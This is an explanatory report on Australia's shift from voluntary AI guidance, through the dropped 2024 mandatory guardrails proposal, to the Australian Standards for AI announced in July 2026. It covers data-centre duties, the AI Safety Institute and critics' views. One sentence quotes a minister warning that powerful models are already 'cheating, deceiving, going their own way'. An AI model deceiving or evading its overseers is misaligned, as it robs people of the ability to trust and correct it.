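# The Australian Standards for AI and the move from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation

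## Australia's AI rules before July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, a set of national rules, on 15 July 2026. The federal government intends to put them to Parliament in early 2027, and they will bind companies if Parliament passes them. In the seven years before the announcement, federal AI policy consisted mostly of voluntary guidance, alongside general laws that Parliament had written for other purposes. The government proposed binding AI rules once during that period, in September 2024, and abandoned them fifteen months later.

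Three kinds of rule could apply to a company whose program for sifting job applications marks women down. Anti-discrimination law already applies, whether a manager or a program does the sifting, because it is technology-neutral. Voluntary guidance would have the company test the program for bias first, but the company faces no penalty if it doesn't. An AI-specific law could make the test compulsory, and a regulator could then pursue the company for not testing, before anyone had missed out on a job. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, made much the same distinction in its submission on the 2024 proposal. It classed the proposal as technology-specific reform meant to work alongside reforms in areas such as copyright and digital platforms.

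Australia had some enforceable AI rules before 2026, but they covered a narrow band of illegal and restricted content. The federal eSafety Commissioner registered an enforceable code for search engines under a general law, the Online Safety Act 2021. The code came into force in March 2024 and requires operators to stop AI-enabled search from returning child sexual abuse material, among other things. The Commissioner followed it in June 2024 with a standard that covers some generative AI services and the platforms that distribute open-source models. Both appear as case studies in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources consultation paper that proposed binding rules.

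### From ethics principles to a voluntary standard

The AI Ethics Principles of 2019, the oldest of the federal instruments, are a voluntary statement of values for organisations that develop or use AI. They include human, social and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; and accountability.

In 2023 the government published a discussion paper asking whether existing arrangements were enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later said the "overwhelming view" in the replies was that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. The government's interim response of January 2024 reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies could not prevent harm. The government nonetheless had officials write a voluntary standard with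 industry as an immediate step, while they developed options for mandatory rules in high-risk settings, according to the department's *Introduction to the standard*.

The voluntary half appeared on 5 September 2024 as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). It contains ten "guardrails", the government's word for measures that an organisation puts around its AI systems. In brief, an organisation should:

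1. set up and publish an accountability process, with an owner for AI use, a strategy and training
2. run a risk management process
3. protect its AI systems and govern the quality and origin of its data
4. test models and systems, then monitor them in use
5. keep meaningful human control
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. let affected people challenge outcomes
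8. share information with other organisations in the AI supply chain
9. keep records from which third parties can assess compliance
10. engage with stakeholders, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness

The standard gives considerable detail under these headings. For example, an organisation following the risk guardrail sets its own tolerance for risk, then assesses each AI system against it for a particular use, and does so again when the use changes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, which sets out the full text, states: "Being voluntary, the standard does not create new legal duties". Much of the text is nevertheless worded like legislation, with "must" in many of the sentences. The standard was addressed to all Australian organisations in the AI supply chain, though most of the practical advice was for deployers, meaning those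 who use an AI system to provide a product or service. Since most deployers use systems that somebody else built, the department added guidance on buying from suppliers.

The department also told businesses that complying with the standard would mean complying with "international laws". That claim is overstated, because the guardrails align with an international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, neither of which is a law.

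A more practical reason to adopt the guardrails was to prepare in case they became compulsory. In the voluntary standard, the department advised organisations to document their risk work because they might need it for "future conformity assessments mandated for use in high-risk settings".

### The mandatory guardrails proposal

On the same day, 5 September 2024, Ed Husic, then industry minister, released a consultation paper on the rules that companies were to prepare for. He took comments until 4 October. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) of the law firm MinterEllison counted 275 published submissions by mid-October.

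The paper argued for new law because the existing laws left gaps. The department agreed that privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and corporations law all applied to AI, but many of those laws put obligations on the business that uses a model and not on the company that trained it. They also tend to take effect only after harm has occurred. A person who wants redress has to prove what happened inside a system that even its owner may not understand, and the duties vary between sectors. Officials therefore wanted preventive duties, which they compared with the safety checks that Australian law already requires before a medicine goes on sale.

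Most of the argument was going to be about the term "high-risk". For AI with known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed six principles instead of a fixed list. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including by defamation, or effects of similar weight
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
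- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

The sixth principle was the severity and extent of all of these. In the worked examples, software that decides whether an applicant suits a job would have counted as high-risk. A rostering system might have, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not have, nor would facial recognition that unlocks its owner's phone. The European Union and Canada had instead listed uses, which gives businesses more certainty but can also cover harmless tools. The department asked for views on both approaches.

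The paper treated general-purpose AI separately, defining it as a model that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes. This includes the large models behind chatbots. Because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, the government proposed applying the guardrails to all such models. It also asked whether a narrower test would be better, such as a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations in training.

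The duties would have fallen on developers and deployers, but not on ordinary users. Developers were those who "design, build, train, adapt or combine" AI models and applications. If a deployer could not inspect or change a model, the developer would have been responsible for the risks of training and testing. The paper left open how much a deployer could modify a model before legally becoming a developer.

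Nine of the ten mandatory guardrails matched the voluntary ones almost word for word. For the tenth, the department replaced stakeholder engagement with a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the guardrails. An organisation would have to complete the assessment before putting the system on the market, then repeat it periodically and after any significant change. The developer, an outside assessor or a government body could carry it out. Some of the shared guardrails also required more than their voluntary versions. Developers of general-purpose models would have to run adversarial tests for dangerous capabilities, organisations would have to give authorities their records on request, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

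How to make all this law was still undecided. The department set out three options:

| Option | How the guardrails would become law | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Amend existing laws one by one | Existing regulators |
| Framework | Pass one law with common definitions and guardrails, then amend other laws to fit | Existing regulators |
| Whole of economy | Pass a single AI Act | Enforcement and monitoring arrangements in the Act itself |

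The mandatory guardrails proposal never became a bill, so no company owed a duty under it. The paper set no fines, but in it the government of the day explained in some detail why it thought voluntary rules were inadequate.

### Guidance again, and existing law

Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in 2025, and the government's tone changed quickly. The news outlet The Nightly described AI regulation as unfinished business from Labor's first term and quoted Treasurer Jim Chalmers on working with Ayres to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails". In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". The critical commentary *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (Barrett, 2025) already treated the guardrails plan as abandoned at that point, although the government had not yet announced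 that it was dropping it.

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, the federal body that promotes responsible use of AI in business, published the next official document, the voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). It replaced the ten guardrails with six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts and planning accordingly, measuring and managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. The guidance has a short version for beginners, called Foundations, and a longer one with detailed steps. The Centre said it had cut redundant language and widened the audience to include developers as well as deployers.

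Most of the 2024 content survives in the short version under new headings. The complaints process is under impacts, for example, and supply-chain transparency is under information. But organisations are under less pressure to do everything. In 2024 they had to adopt all ten guardrails to have completely adopted the standard, whereas the National AI Centre now told them they need not do everything at once and sorted the actions into "getting started" and "next steps". Data governance and cybersecurity, a whole guardrail in 2024, became a single action under testing because organisations should already have separate frameworks for them. Records kept under the voluntary standard were meant to let third parties assess compliance, but under Foundations they let an organisation audit and review itself. This makes sense for a small business trying its first chatbot, and it fits the government no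 longer expecting outside assessment.

The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. It is a policy document for the whole federal government, with three goals: to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. It imposes no duties on companies. The safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relies on what the department called "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Each regulator would keep handling AI in its own field, and the government would change particular laws where it found specific harms. Examples include reviews of AI in healthcare, an update of the Privacy Act and further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. The plan offered businesses in general the six practices and a guide to labelling AI-generated content. The department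 added that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails proposal, even to withdraw it. Readers immediately inferred the withdrawal from the reliance on existing law and from what Ayres said on the day. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called it a "major reversal". MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, likewise told clients that the plan meant no standalone AI Act and no mandate for the guardrails.

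The plan set up an AI Safety Institute. The government had announced it a week earlier, on 25 November according to the technology policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. On the day of the plan, Ayres gave the institute $29.9 million, placed it in the industry department and said it would start in early 2026. Its staff monitor and test AI systems and pass what they learn to ministers and regulators. They look at "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer trained it, and at "downstream" harms to the people it is used on. The department also lists agreements with frontier AI labs on safety and security, and joint tests with other countries of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

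The Institute cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. When Sarah Ferguson of the ABC asked Ayres about this on the evening of the launch, he first said that the government would build the Institute's capability carefully. When she asked again, he said that "right now it's going to advise", while departments and regulators had the responsibility to act (*Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*). This arrangement works if some regulator has a law that fits the problem. If an Institute test found a dangerous capability in a model that had not yet hurt anyone, it is not obvious which regulator that would be, which is the gap the 2024 paper had described. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that by July 2026 the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, was calling the Institute "a national testing capability" and warning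 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

### Why the government dropped the guardrails

At the launch of the plan, Ayres gave the official reasons against a catch-all AI statute in *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*. He said the technology was changing daily, so a "set and forget" law might not keep people safe. He also said that Australia's laws on privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer protection already applied to AI, and that a catch-all statute could duplicate rules and make it unclear which regulator was responsible for what.

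Ayres's reasons have some merit, and the last is strong in a country with separate regulators for banking, companies, medicines and online safety. But they do not fully explain why the government changed its mind. The warning about catch-all legislation applies to a single AI Act, which was only one of the three options in the 2024 paper. Ayres's reasons do not explain why the government declined the domain-specific option, which would have added the guardrails to existing laws one at a time and left existing regulators in charge of their fields. The "set and forget" objection does not explain the change well either, because the department had specified in 2024 that the guardrails should evolve with the technology.

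The claim that existing law is good enough contradicts what the same department wrote in September 2024, when it called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. A Treasury review had since found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others, with only minor points to clarify. But the review covered one area of law, which mostly helps people after something has gone wrong. When Ferguson asked about the reversal, Ayres replied that the government had "worked our way through a process" and was watching what other governments did, but he named no finding that addressed the 2024 paper's concern.

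MinterEllison thought the government's light-touch approach was "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation". In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, on the day, Gilbert asked Ayres whether the government had taken a soft approach to avoid scaring investors. Ayres denied this, saying the "primary reason" was that the approach was the right way to keep Australians safe, and that further regulation remained possible. Gilbert also relayed an academic's complaint that using existing law on AI was like using traffic laws on drones, which Ayres called "a bit of a tangled metaphor".

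The investment theory is plausible and has circumstantial support. Chalmers had talked about gains as well as guardrails, and in the release that accompanied the plan Ayres promoted private investments that could grow beyond $100 billion. But the theory is still an inference, because no minister gave investment as the reason and Ayres denied that it was the main one. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, the foreign-policy think tank that had hosted the speech, criticised the reliance on older legislation as "a structural gamble" without addressing the motive for it. It said Ayres had not explained how the government would manage risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security.

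### Expectations for data centres

Ayres had promised separate national principles for the data centres that run AI in the launch speech. On television that evening, Ferguson asked whether companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would have to supply their own energy, and Ayres said this was "absolutely part of the discussion" with the states. He pointed to a solar farm north of Albury that Microsoft's contracts were helping to pay for.

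That discussion led to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), released on 23 March 2026. The government's five Data Centre Expectations apply to three types of new or expanded site: hyperscale centres (very large sites run by cloud companies), co-location sites (where many customers rent space), and large AI computing centres, or "AI factories". They do not cover small local facilities or a business's own on-site server rooms.

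- **National interest.** Operators should benefit the economy and local communities, protect sensitive data and control access to their sites.
- **Energy.** New centres should not push up power prices. They should secure additional clean generation or storage to offset their demand, pay their share of transmission and distribution costs, and be flexible about when they draw power.
- **Water.** Operators should use efficient cooling and, where possible, water unfit for drinking. They should also pay their share of infrastructure costs and report their use publicly.
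- **Jobs.** They should create secure, well-paid work and invest in apprenticeships and other training.
- **Research.** Providers of large-scale computing should give Australian start-ups, researchers and not-for-profits access on favourable terms, and base engineers and researchers in Australia.

The document contains hardly any numbers. The government did not say how much new generation would offset a given demand, how many litres of water a data centre might use or what terms count as favourable. Ayres, Bowen and Charlton were a little blunter in their joint ministerial release, *An Australian approach to AI*, saying they expected operators to "underwrite new renewable power supply".

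Ignoring the expectations was not itself illegal. The industry department stated that they did not change existing legal obligations, and the law firm Pinsent Masons said that the framework created no new ones. The sanction was lower priority in federal regulatory assessments. Officials would give priority to the proposals that fitted the expectations best and none to energy-intensive proposals that did not closely fit them, though the owners of those proposals could still apply and win approval.

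The force of that threat depended on the project. For a developer racing competitors to open a site, months of delay might cost more than a solar contract. Losing priority would matter little to a developer whose project needed little from federal regulators, unless the states applied the expectations in their own approvals. The federal government had promised to work with the states on this but could not assume they would do it. The document also did not specify what would happen to an operator who promised new generation, got priority and then failed to build it. Less than four months later, on the day Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, Ayres told an interviewer that it was "now time to move to make those standards mandatory".

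## The announcement of 15 July 2026 and the government's case for it

Albanese announced the Standards in the Great Hall of the University of Sydney, where he had studied economics in the 1980s. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the audience included people from technology companies, the arts, law, health and science, and afterwards he met Robin Khuda, the founder of the data centre company AirTrunk. He was also speaking to his own party. Middleton (2026) wrote in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that some people in the Labor Party wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others wanted to "put the whole thing in a box". In Middleton's account, Albanese stepped in to take control of the debate as the party's national conference approached.

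The promise of legislation was a change of position for Ayres, who had argued against an AI statute seven months earlier. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Karvelas reminded him that she had asked him about legislation before and that the government had not seemed keen.

### What took effect and what remained a promise

The only change Albanese made on 15 July 2026 was to set up the Office of AI in his own department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised the other measures as future law or left them to consultation.

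He promised two kinds of law. One would require operators of "the next generation of large-scale data centres" to pay for new power supply and minimise their water use. The other would give Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists control over whether AI companies train on their work, and at what price. He did not say how big a data centre has to be to count as large-scale, how artists would exercise their control, what the penalties would be or who would enforce them.

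The media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, did not quite match the speech. It added a duty to cut power use when the grid needs it, which Albanese had not mentioned on stage, and left out his most demanding pledge, that data centres would put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. Neither document is a bill, so the difference has no legal effect, but a company pricing a new site that week could not have worked out its obligations from the two texts.

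The government left much of the design to consultation. Albanese said it would work with industry and Australia's trading partners on faster decisions, supporting infrastructure and "genuine community engagement". The Attorney-General was already consulting on copyright. On the location of data centres, Albanese said only that there was room for them without competing with housing, and that he would work with every level of government. He also needed the agreement of the premiers and chief ministers, which he planned to seek at National Cabinet in August.

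AI safety, the main subject of the mandatory guardrails proposal, was largely missing from the July promises. The three ministers said they would outline "AI consumer safety priorities in coming weeks", building on the AI Safety Institute. They did not say those priorities would be binding.

### The Office of AI

The Office of AI coordinates work across the federal government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in *Office of AI*, gave it two jobs: to "design and legislate" the new standard with other agencies, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The government wants companies to do more training, the computing-heavy process of building a model, in the country. The same officials are therefore drafting rules for data centres and trying to attract the companies that would have to obey them. Governments often combine such jobs, but here a company negotiating an investment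 is dealing with the unit that designs its obligations.

The department's published description of the Office includes no head, budget or staff number. It also mentions no power to inspect a site, approve a project or fine anyone. The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected to this on the day of the announcement, and Rintoul, in *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*, quoted his call for an independent regulator "with real statutory powers". The Prime Minister set up the Office by administrative decision, so a later prime minister could move or close it without asking Parliament.

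Rintoul reported that Albanese put the Office in his own department because AI is a national challenge that reaches into every portfolio. In the speech, Albanese listed the ministers already working on parts of it. The energy minister was dealing with the states and the energy market bodies, and the Treasurer was working on AI's role in productivity. The employment minister was talking to employers and unions, the education minister was discussing schools, and the communications minister was designing a "digital duty of care" for online services. The defence and home affairs ministers were handling national security. Albanese described this as a response "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". A unit in the industry department would have had to negotiate with these ministers' departments as an equal, whereas the Prime Minister's department is better placed to settle disputes between them. Ayres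 and Charlton still work on the design of the Standards.

### How wide the Standards were in July

Some lawyers described the Standards as much wider than the duties Albanese had announced. White & Case told clients in *Australian AI Update* (2026) that the framework would join the "economic, social, national security and environmental dimensions" of AI, and attributed to the government the claim that Australia would be the first country to do this. Corrs Chambers Westgarth used a very similar list in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, as did ChannelNews in *Albanese Unveils 'World-First' AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres*, which appeared on the day of the speech and attributed the list to the government. Neither the speech nor the release contains this wording. The accounts are similar enough that they may draw on a government briefing, but this is a guess.

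After going through the rules for data centres in the speech, Albanese said that "these location, energy and water obligations" involved every level of government, and that this was why the country needed national standards. He then claimed that Australia would be first to bring "these issues into a single, national framework". In this context, "these issues" are where data centres go and how much power and water they use.

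Albanese's sentence took on a broader meaning as others repeated it. SBS News, in *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026), placed it directly after a list that included energy, copyright, education and labour rights. The University of Sydney paraphrased it as "issues around AI". The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, replaced Albanese's "these" with "[AI]" when quoting it.

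The wider reading is understandable, because Albanese did talk about all four considerations. He attached duties to some of them and left the others to ministers' existing work:

| Consideration | What Albanese talked about | Duties he named |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Jobs, productivity, investment, a stronger Australian AI industry, household power prices | Data centres pay for new power supply, grid connection and extra water infrastructure; artists control the price of their work |
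| Social | Work, schools, chatbots and children, community engagement, culture | Artists control the use of their work in training |
| Security | Defence, extremist propaganda, disinformation, dependence on foreign technology | None |
| Environmental | Renewable power, scarce water | Data centres add renewable generation and firming, minimise water use and use energy efficiently |

The mismatch is clearest on security. Albanese warned that extremists and foreign states already use AI to make propaganda aimed at young people, and said agencies were working on the problem with Australia's intelligence partners, but he proposed no new obligation on AI companies to prevent it. On jobs, he said companies would "need to invest in skills and training to be successful", which is closer to advice than to a rule.

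But he also said the March expectations would become mandatory, and those covered apprenticeships, the protection of sensitive data and cheap computing for researchers. If the bill carried over all five expectations, the last column of the table would be fuller. The ministers did not commit to carrying them all over in July. When an interviewer asked whether Australian firms would have guaranteed access to the computing power that the country attracts, Ayres answered in *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke* that the government would be "approaching" this area in the expectations and in the "broader standards".

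Ayres mostly described a law about data centres. In *Interview on Triple J Hack with Dave Marchese*, he summed up the day's announcement as "AI standards for large data centres" together with the new office. Rintoul reports that after another Ayres interview that day, the opposition's digital economy spokesman, Aaron Violi, complained that the government had confused two separate matters and asked which of them it meant to legislate. In *From Principles to Power Points*, Clayton Utz told clients that the Standards would bring large AI data centres into one regulatory framework, a description closer to the speech than White & Case's.

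The government later widened its description of the framework. Albanese told the Business Council of Australia on 25 August that the framework should also ensure that companies develop AI safely and securely, according to MLex's summary of the speech in *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026).

### Why Australia can set conditions, and why now

Albanese started from the premise that AI is coming whatever Australia does, so the country can only choose how it arrives. He said that no government can "turn back the clock, or press pause", and that by trying to, Australia would lose the benefits of AI while remaining exposed to risks created elsewhere.

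Albanese argued that a country of Australia's size has a say in that because AI needs a "physical, material footprint". Large models need land, energy and computing power. He said Australia has what investors look for, including space, sunlight, minerals, skilled graduates and a trustworthy legal system. Australia can require companies that want these things to accept conditions in return.

This is a good argument for regulating data centres, and it partly explains why the July duties were mostly about them. It is a weaker argument for regulating AI in general, because an American company can sell a chatbot to Australians without building anything in Australia, so the government has no site approval to withhold. To control what that chatbot does, Australia would have to rely on its power over companies that sell to Australian customers.

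Albanese's preferred precedent is the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which he announced in September 2024. Critics called it too late and too hard, he said, and more than 20 nations have since introduced similar age restrictions or are doing so. He asked the audience to imagine that the world had acted a decade earlier, when it first understood the platforms' risks. He argued that AI offers a chance to act early because governments are addressing it sooner and Australia has "the advantage of geography".

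The ban shows that Australia can legislate against the wishes of large foreign companies and that other governments may follow. Albanese offered no evidence that children are better off, and the number of governments copying the ban doesn't show that they are. The ban also slightly weakens the point about geography. It applies to platforms because Australians use them, wherever the servers are, so Australia evidently didn't need to control the land to act.

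His argument about timing rested on bargaining power. He said Australia could not return to the subject "after companies have built whatever they want, wherever they want", and then reopen negotiations. A developer has more reason to agree to terms while it still needs a permit and a grid connection than after it has finished a data centre and can point to its contracts and sunk costs. His proposed power duty follows the same logic by applying to the next generation of centres.

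Charlton has used the United States as the example of what happens when governments wait. He said that legislators in at least eleven states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new data centres, and that local opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. In PJM, the country's largest electricity market, a typical family faced an increase of around $70 a month in its electricity bill by 2028. He also described a couple in Georgia whose taps ran dry months after work began on a data centre next door.

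These figures support the claim that unregulated building can turn the public against an industry. They are less useful for forecasting Australian power bills, because much of the increase in PJM came through auctions that pay generators to be available in future years, and eastern Australia's main market has no such auction. The story of the dry taps is an anecdote, and the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

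### One set of rules, with limits

In Australia's federal system, state and local governments control most decisions about where a data centre can go, and the states also have much of the responsibility for water. Albanese spoke of "overlapping powers" and warned that if Australia went into the world market as "a disparate collection of states and councils and companies and firms", others would write the rules. He said national standards would put every level of government "on the same page", and he expected them to lead to faster approvals and simpler compliance checks.

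He did not say how many systems overlap, or that the federal law would replace the states' planning systems. Clayton Utz later counted nine governments in *Nine governments, one rulebook*: the six states, the two self-governing mainland territories and the federal government. A shared standard could save a developer time, since the same evidence about power and water might satisfy every state. But if each state keeps its own application process and adds the national standard, the developer has one more set of rules to meet.

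Albanese compared the task with the coordinated approaches that earlier governments developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s, but didn't elaborate. Aviation was harder to coordinate than his brief comparison suggests. The federal Parliament passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920, but in 1936 the High Court held the federal rules invalid for a pilot flying within a single state. Voters refused to change the constitution the following year, so the states had to pass matching laws to give aviation national rules.

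The regulation of genetic engineering is the closer parallel. In the 1990s a federal advisory committee oversaw the field under guidelines that were not legally binding. Parliament replaced this system with the Gene Technology Act 2000, which created a regulator that could issue licences. The July plan also involved moving from guidance to law, but it included no equivalent regulator.

Albanese also said the government was not trying to write a law against everything that might go wrong, because such a law could drive the investment away altogether. He wanted rules that could keep up with the technology "without the bureaucracy having to contemplate every modification". Ayres had raised the same worry about investment in December 2025 as a reason to have no AI statute, but Albanese used it to argue for a narrow and adaptable one.

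How the law would adapt is unclear. If Parliament writes the duties into an Act, changing them will take another Act. If Parliament lets a minister or an agency write the detailed standards, the standards can be changed quickly, but a company planning a data centre to run for decades will know less about its future duties. Albanese promised investors certainty in the same speech, and drafting the bill will mean trading off that certainty against the ability to adapt.

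### Rules as a way to attract investment

The government argues that regulation and investment depend on each other. "You have to do both together, or you will achieve neither", Charlton told Middleton. He reasons that companies will get the opportunity to build only if the public feels safe. Ministers call this public acceptance a "social licence". An industry normally earns or loses such a licence informally, but in Albanese and colleagues' release Charlton promised to make it "clear and enforceable". In effect, the government would turn what the public expects of a data centre into legal conditions.

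Albanese said more directly that getting the rules right would "enhance our appeal to international investors" by making approvals clearer and faster. FBC News, in *'Getting this right'* (2026), presented this as a reply to Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had said that its investment in Australia would depend on certainty about copyright, though it had reportedly not asked for an exemption. Anthropic was already a prospective investor. Computer Weekly, in *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*, reported that the company had signed a memorandum with the government in April to explore operations in line with the Data Centre Expectations.

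The speech was an incomplete reply to Anthropic. Albanese ruled out AI companies taking Australian work without the artist's control, but he did not say whom a company would have to pay, how much, or how it could get permission from thousands of people at once. Companies that wanted certainty about copyright still had to wait. The argument is stronger on power and water, where a known obligation, even an expensive one, may be easier to finance than the risk that a local campaign will stop the project. Whether this holds depends on how much the obligations cost, and the government had not published the details needed to judge that in July.

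### The claim to be first in the world

Albanese said that Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into one national framework. In the release, he and other ministers said that their framework "for large data centres and AI training" would be the first that any government had legislated. The ADM+S Centre called Albanese's claim "overstated" and cited the European Union's AI Act. That criticism is right if the claim is about AI in general, as the centre took it to be. The EU is not a country, but South Korea is, and it also has an AI law.

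The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets further duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. These were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

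South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. Those that provide "high-impact" AI, for example in healthcare or hiring, must manage its risks and have a person oversee it. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also assess and reduce risks, and large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

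| Subject | Australia's July plan | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | None | Several | None |
| High-risk uses | No new duties | Duties on developers and deployers | Duties on AI businesses |
| Most powerful models | No safety duties | Testing, security and incident reports | Risk assessment and reduction |
| AI-generated content | No labelling duty | Labelling | Labelling |
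| Copyright in training | Control for artists, method undecided | Copyright policy and summary of training data | No specific duty |
| Power and water for data centres | New supply, connection costs, water limits | No duties on sites; developers document a model's energy use | State support for building data centres, no power or water duties |

Australia was behind on most of these subjects in July because it had only made promises, while the two laws compared here had been enacted. Its promises went further on data centres and copyright. The EU requires many data centres to report their energy and water use under a separate energy-efficiency law, but the AI Act does not make them pay for new electricity generation. EU copyright law generally lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so Albanese's promise to give artists control would be stricter.

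A narrow version of the claim is plausible because neither the EU nor South Korea has put binding rules on data centre power, water and location into the same law as copyright rules for AI training. The individual parts are less novel. Ireland's energy regulator, for instance, decided in December 2025 that new data centres must bring generation or storage to match their demand. Even the narrow claim is a prediction that will come true only if the Australian Parliament passes such a law first. The gap on safety may also shrink. The Straits Times article *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in November Albanese added two requirements to the plan, independent checks of frontier models and mandatory reporting of breaches, which resemble duties the EU already imposes.

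## The case that the Standards cover too little

The July plan set duties for the owners of large data centres and promised artists control over the use of their work in AI training. It set no duties for banks that use AI to refuse loans, employers that use it to rank job applicants, or hospitals, police forces and government agencies. All of them could keep using AI under voluntary guidance and general law. Several academics, a Lowy Institute commentator and a former Labor minister thought the plan covered too little, although many of the academics liked what it contained.

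### What the critics wanted covered

In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, Matulionyte (2026), a law academic at Macquarie University, called the Office of AI and the Standards "a good starting point". But Matulionyte wrote that the government still had much to do about other risks, including misinformation, deceptive deepfakes, anti-democratic propaganda and unsafe health apps.

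A Lowy Institute commentator was more specific about what to regulate, writing that the Standards "must also deal with the systems themselves", particularly in government decisions, workplaces, health, justice, defence and critical infrastructure. The aim was to settle what evidence people should require before trusting these systems, not to ban them. The commentator argued that human oversight requires a person who understands the system well enough to question it, has the authority to reject its recommendation, and remains accountable for the decision.

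Whether software treats people fairly depends on how a company built it and how an organisation uses it, not on who paid for the data centre's power supply. A data centre operator could therefore obey every duty Albanese announced while a customer ran discriminatory software in the building. The government cannot easily argue that other laws cover this problem, because its own industry department found in 2024 that they did not. Fraser (2026), who researches law and accountability at Queensland University of Technology, complained in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that ministers had dropped the mandatory guardrails "with almost no explanation", although these were the product of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice.

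The Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of academics' comments on the speech, contains a lot of praise but also similar complaints. Rebecca Johnson, who evaluates AI systems at the University of Sydney, thought the speech was strong but wanted enforceable requirements and consequences when systems fail. She also thought Australia was nowhere near ready for AI agents, which plan, use tools and act over time. Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra welcomed the plan but noted that not all AI depends on data centres, and wanted rules for the whole supply chain. Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, asked for more on young people's safety online and on threats to democracy.

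Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, said that using generative AI to develop a biological weapon might not be illegal in Australia, and compared it to leaving the unassembled parts of a machine gun on a coffee table. This is doubtful as a general statement, since a 1976 Act prohibits developing biological weapons. But it is less clear when asking a chatbot for designs becomes "developing" a weapon, and the Act puts no duty on the company that runs the chatbot.

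Daniel Angus, a professor of digital communication at Queensland University of Technology, responded to the objection that Australia has little power over AI that foreign companies build elsewhere. He said that Australia doesn't manufacture every product sold in the country, yet companies routinely adapt their products to its laws.

But wider rules would be harder to write. Eduardo Velloso, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, recalled that organisations produced close to 100 sets of AI ethics principles around 2018 and 2019, which could not be enforced and often conflicted with each other. For example, explaining an AI decision can reveal the private data behind it. He also said that human oversight "sounds great, but does not scale". If he is right, the Lowy commentator's version of oversight would be practical only for a limited set of serious decisions, which Parliament would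 have to define. The 2024 proposal had the same difficulty defining "high-risk".

### The critic inside Labor

Ed Husic, who released the mandatory guardrails proposal when he was industry minister, attacked the government's approach on Sky News the day before the speech. According to FBC News, he said that giving big technology companies a social licence was "sadly doomed to failure". He argued that governments had tried self-regulation for a couple of decades and it hadn't worked. He also said that self-regulation would not work financially for these companies, and that none of them would bring in guardrails on its own.

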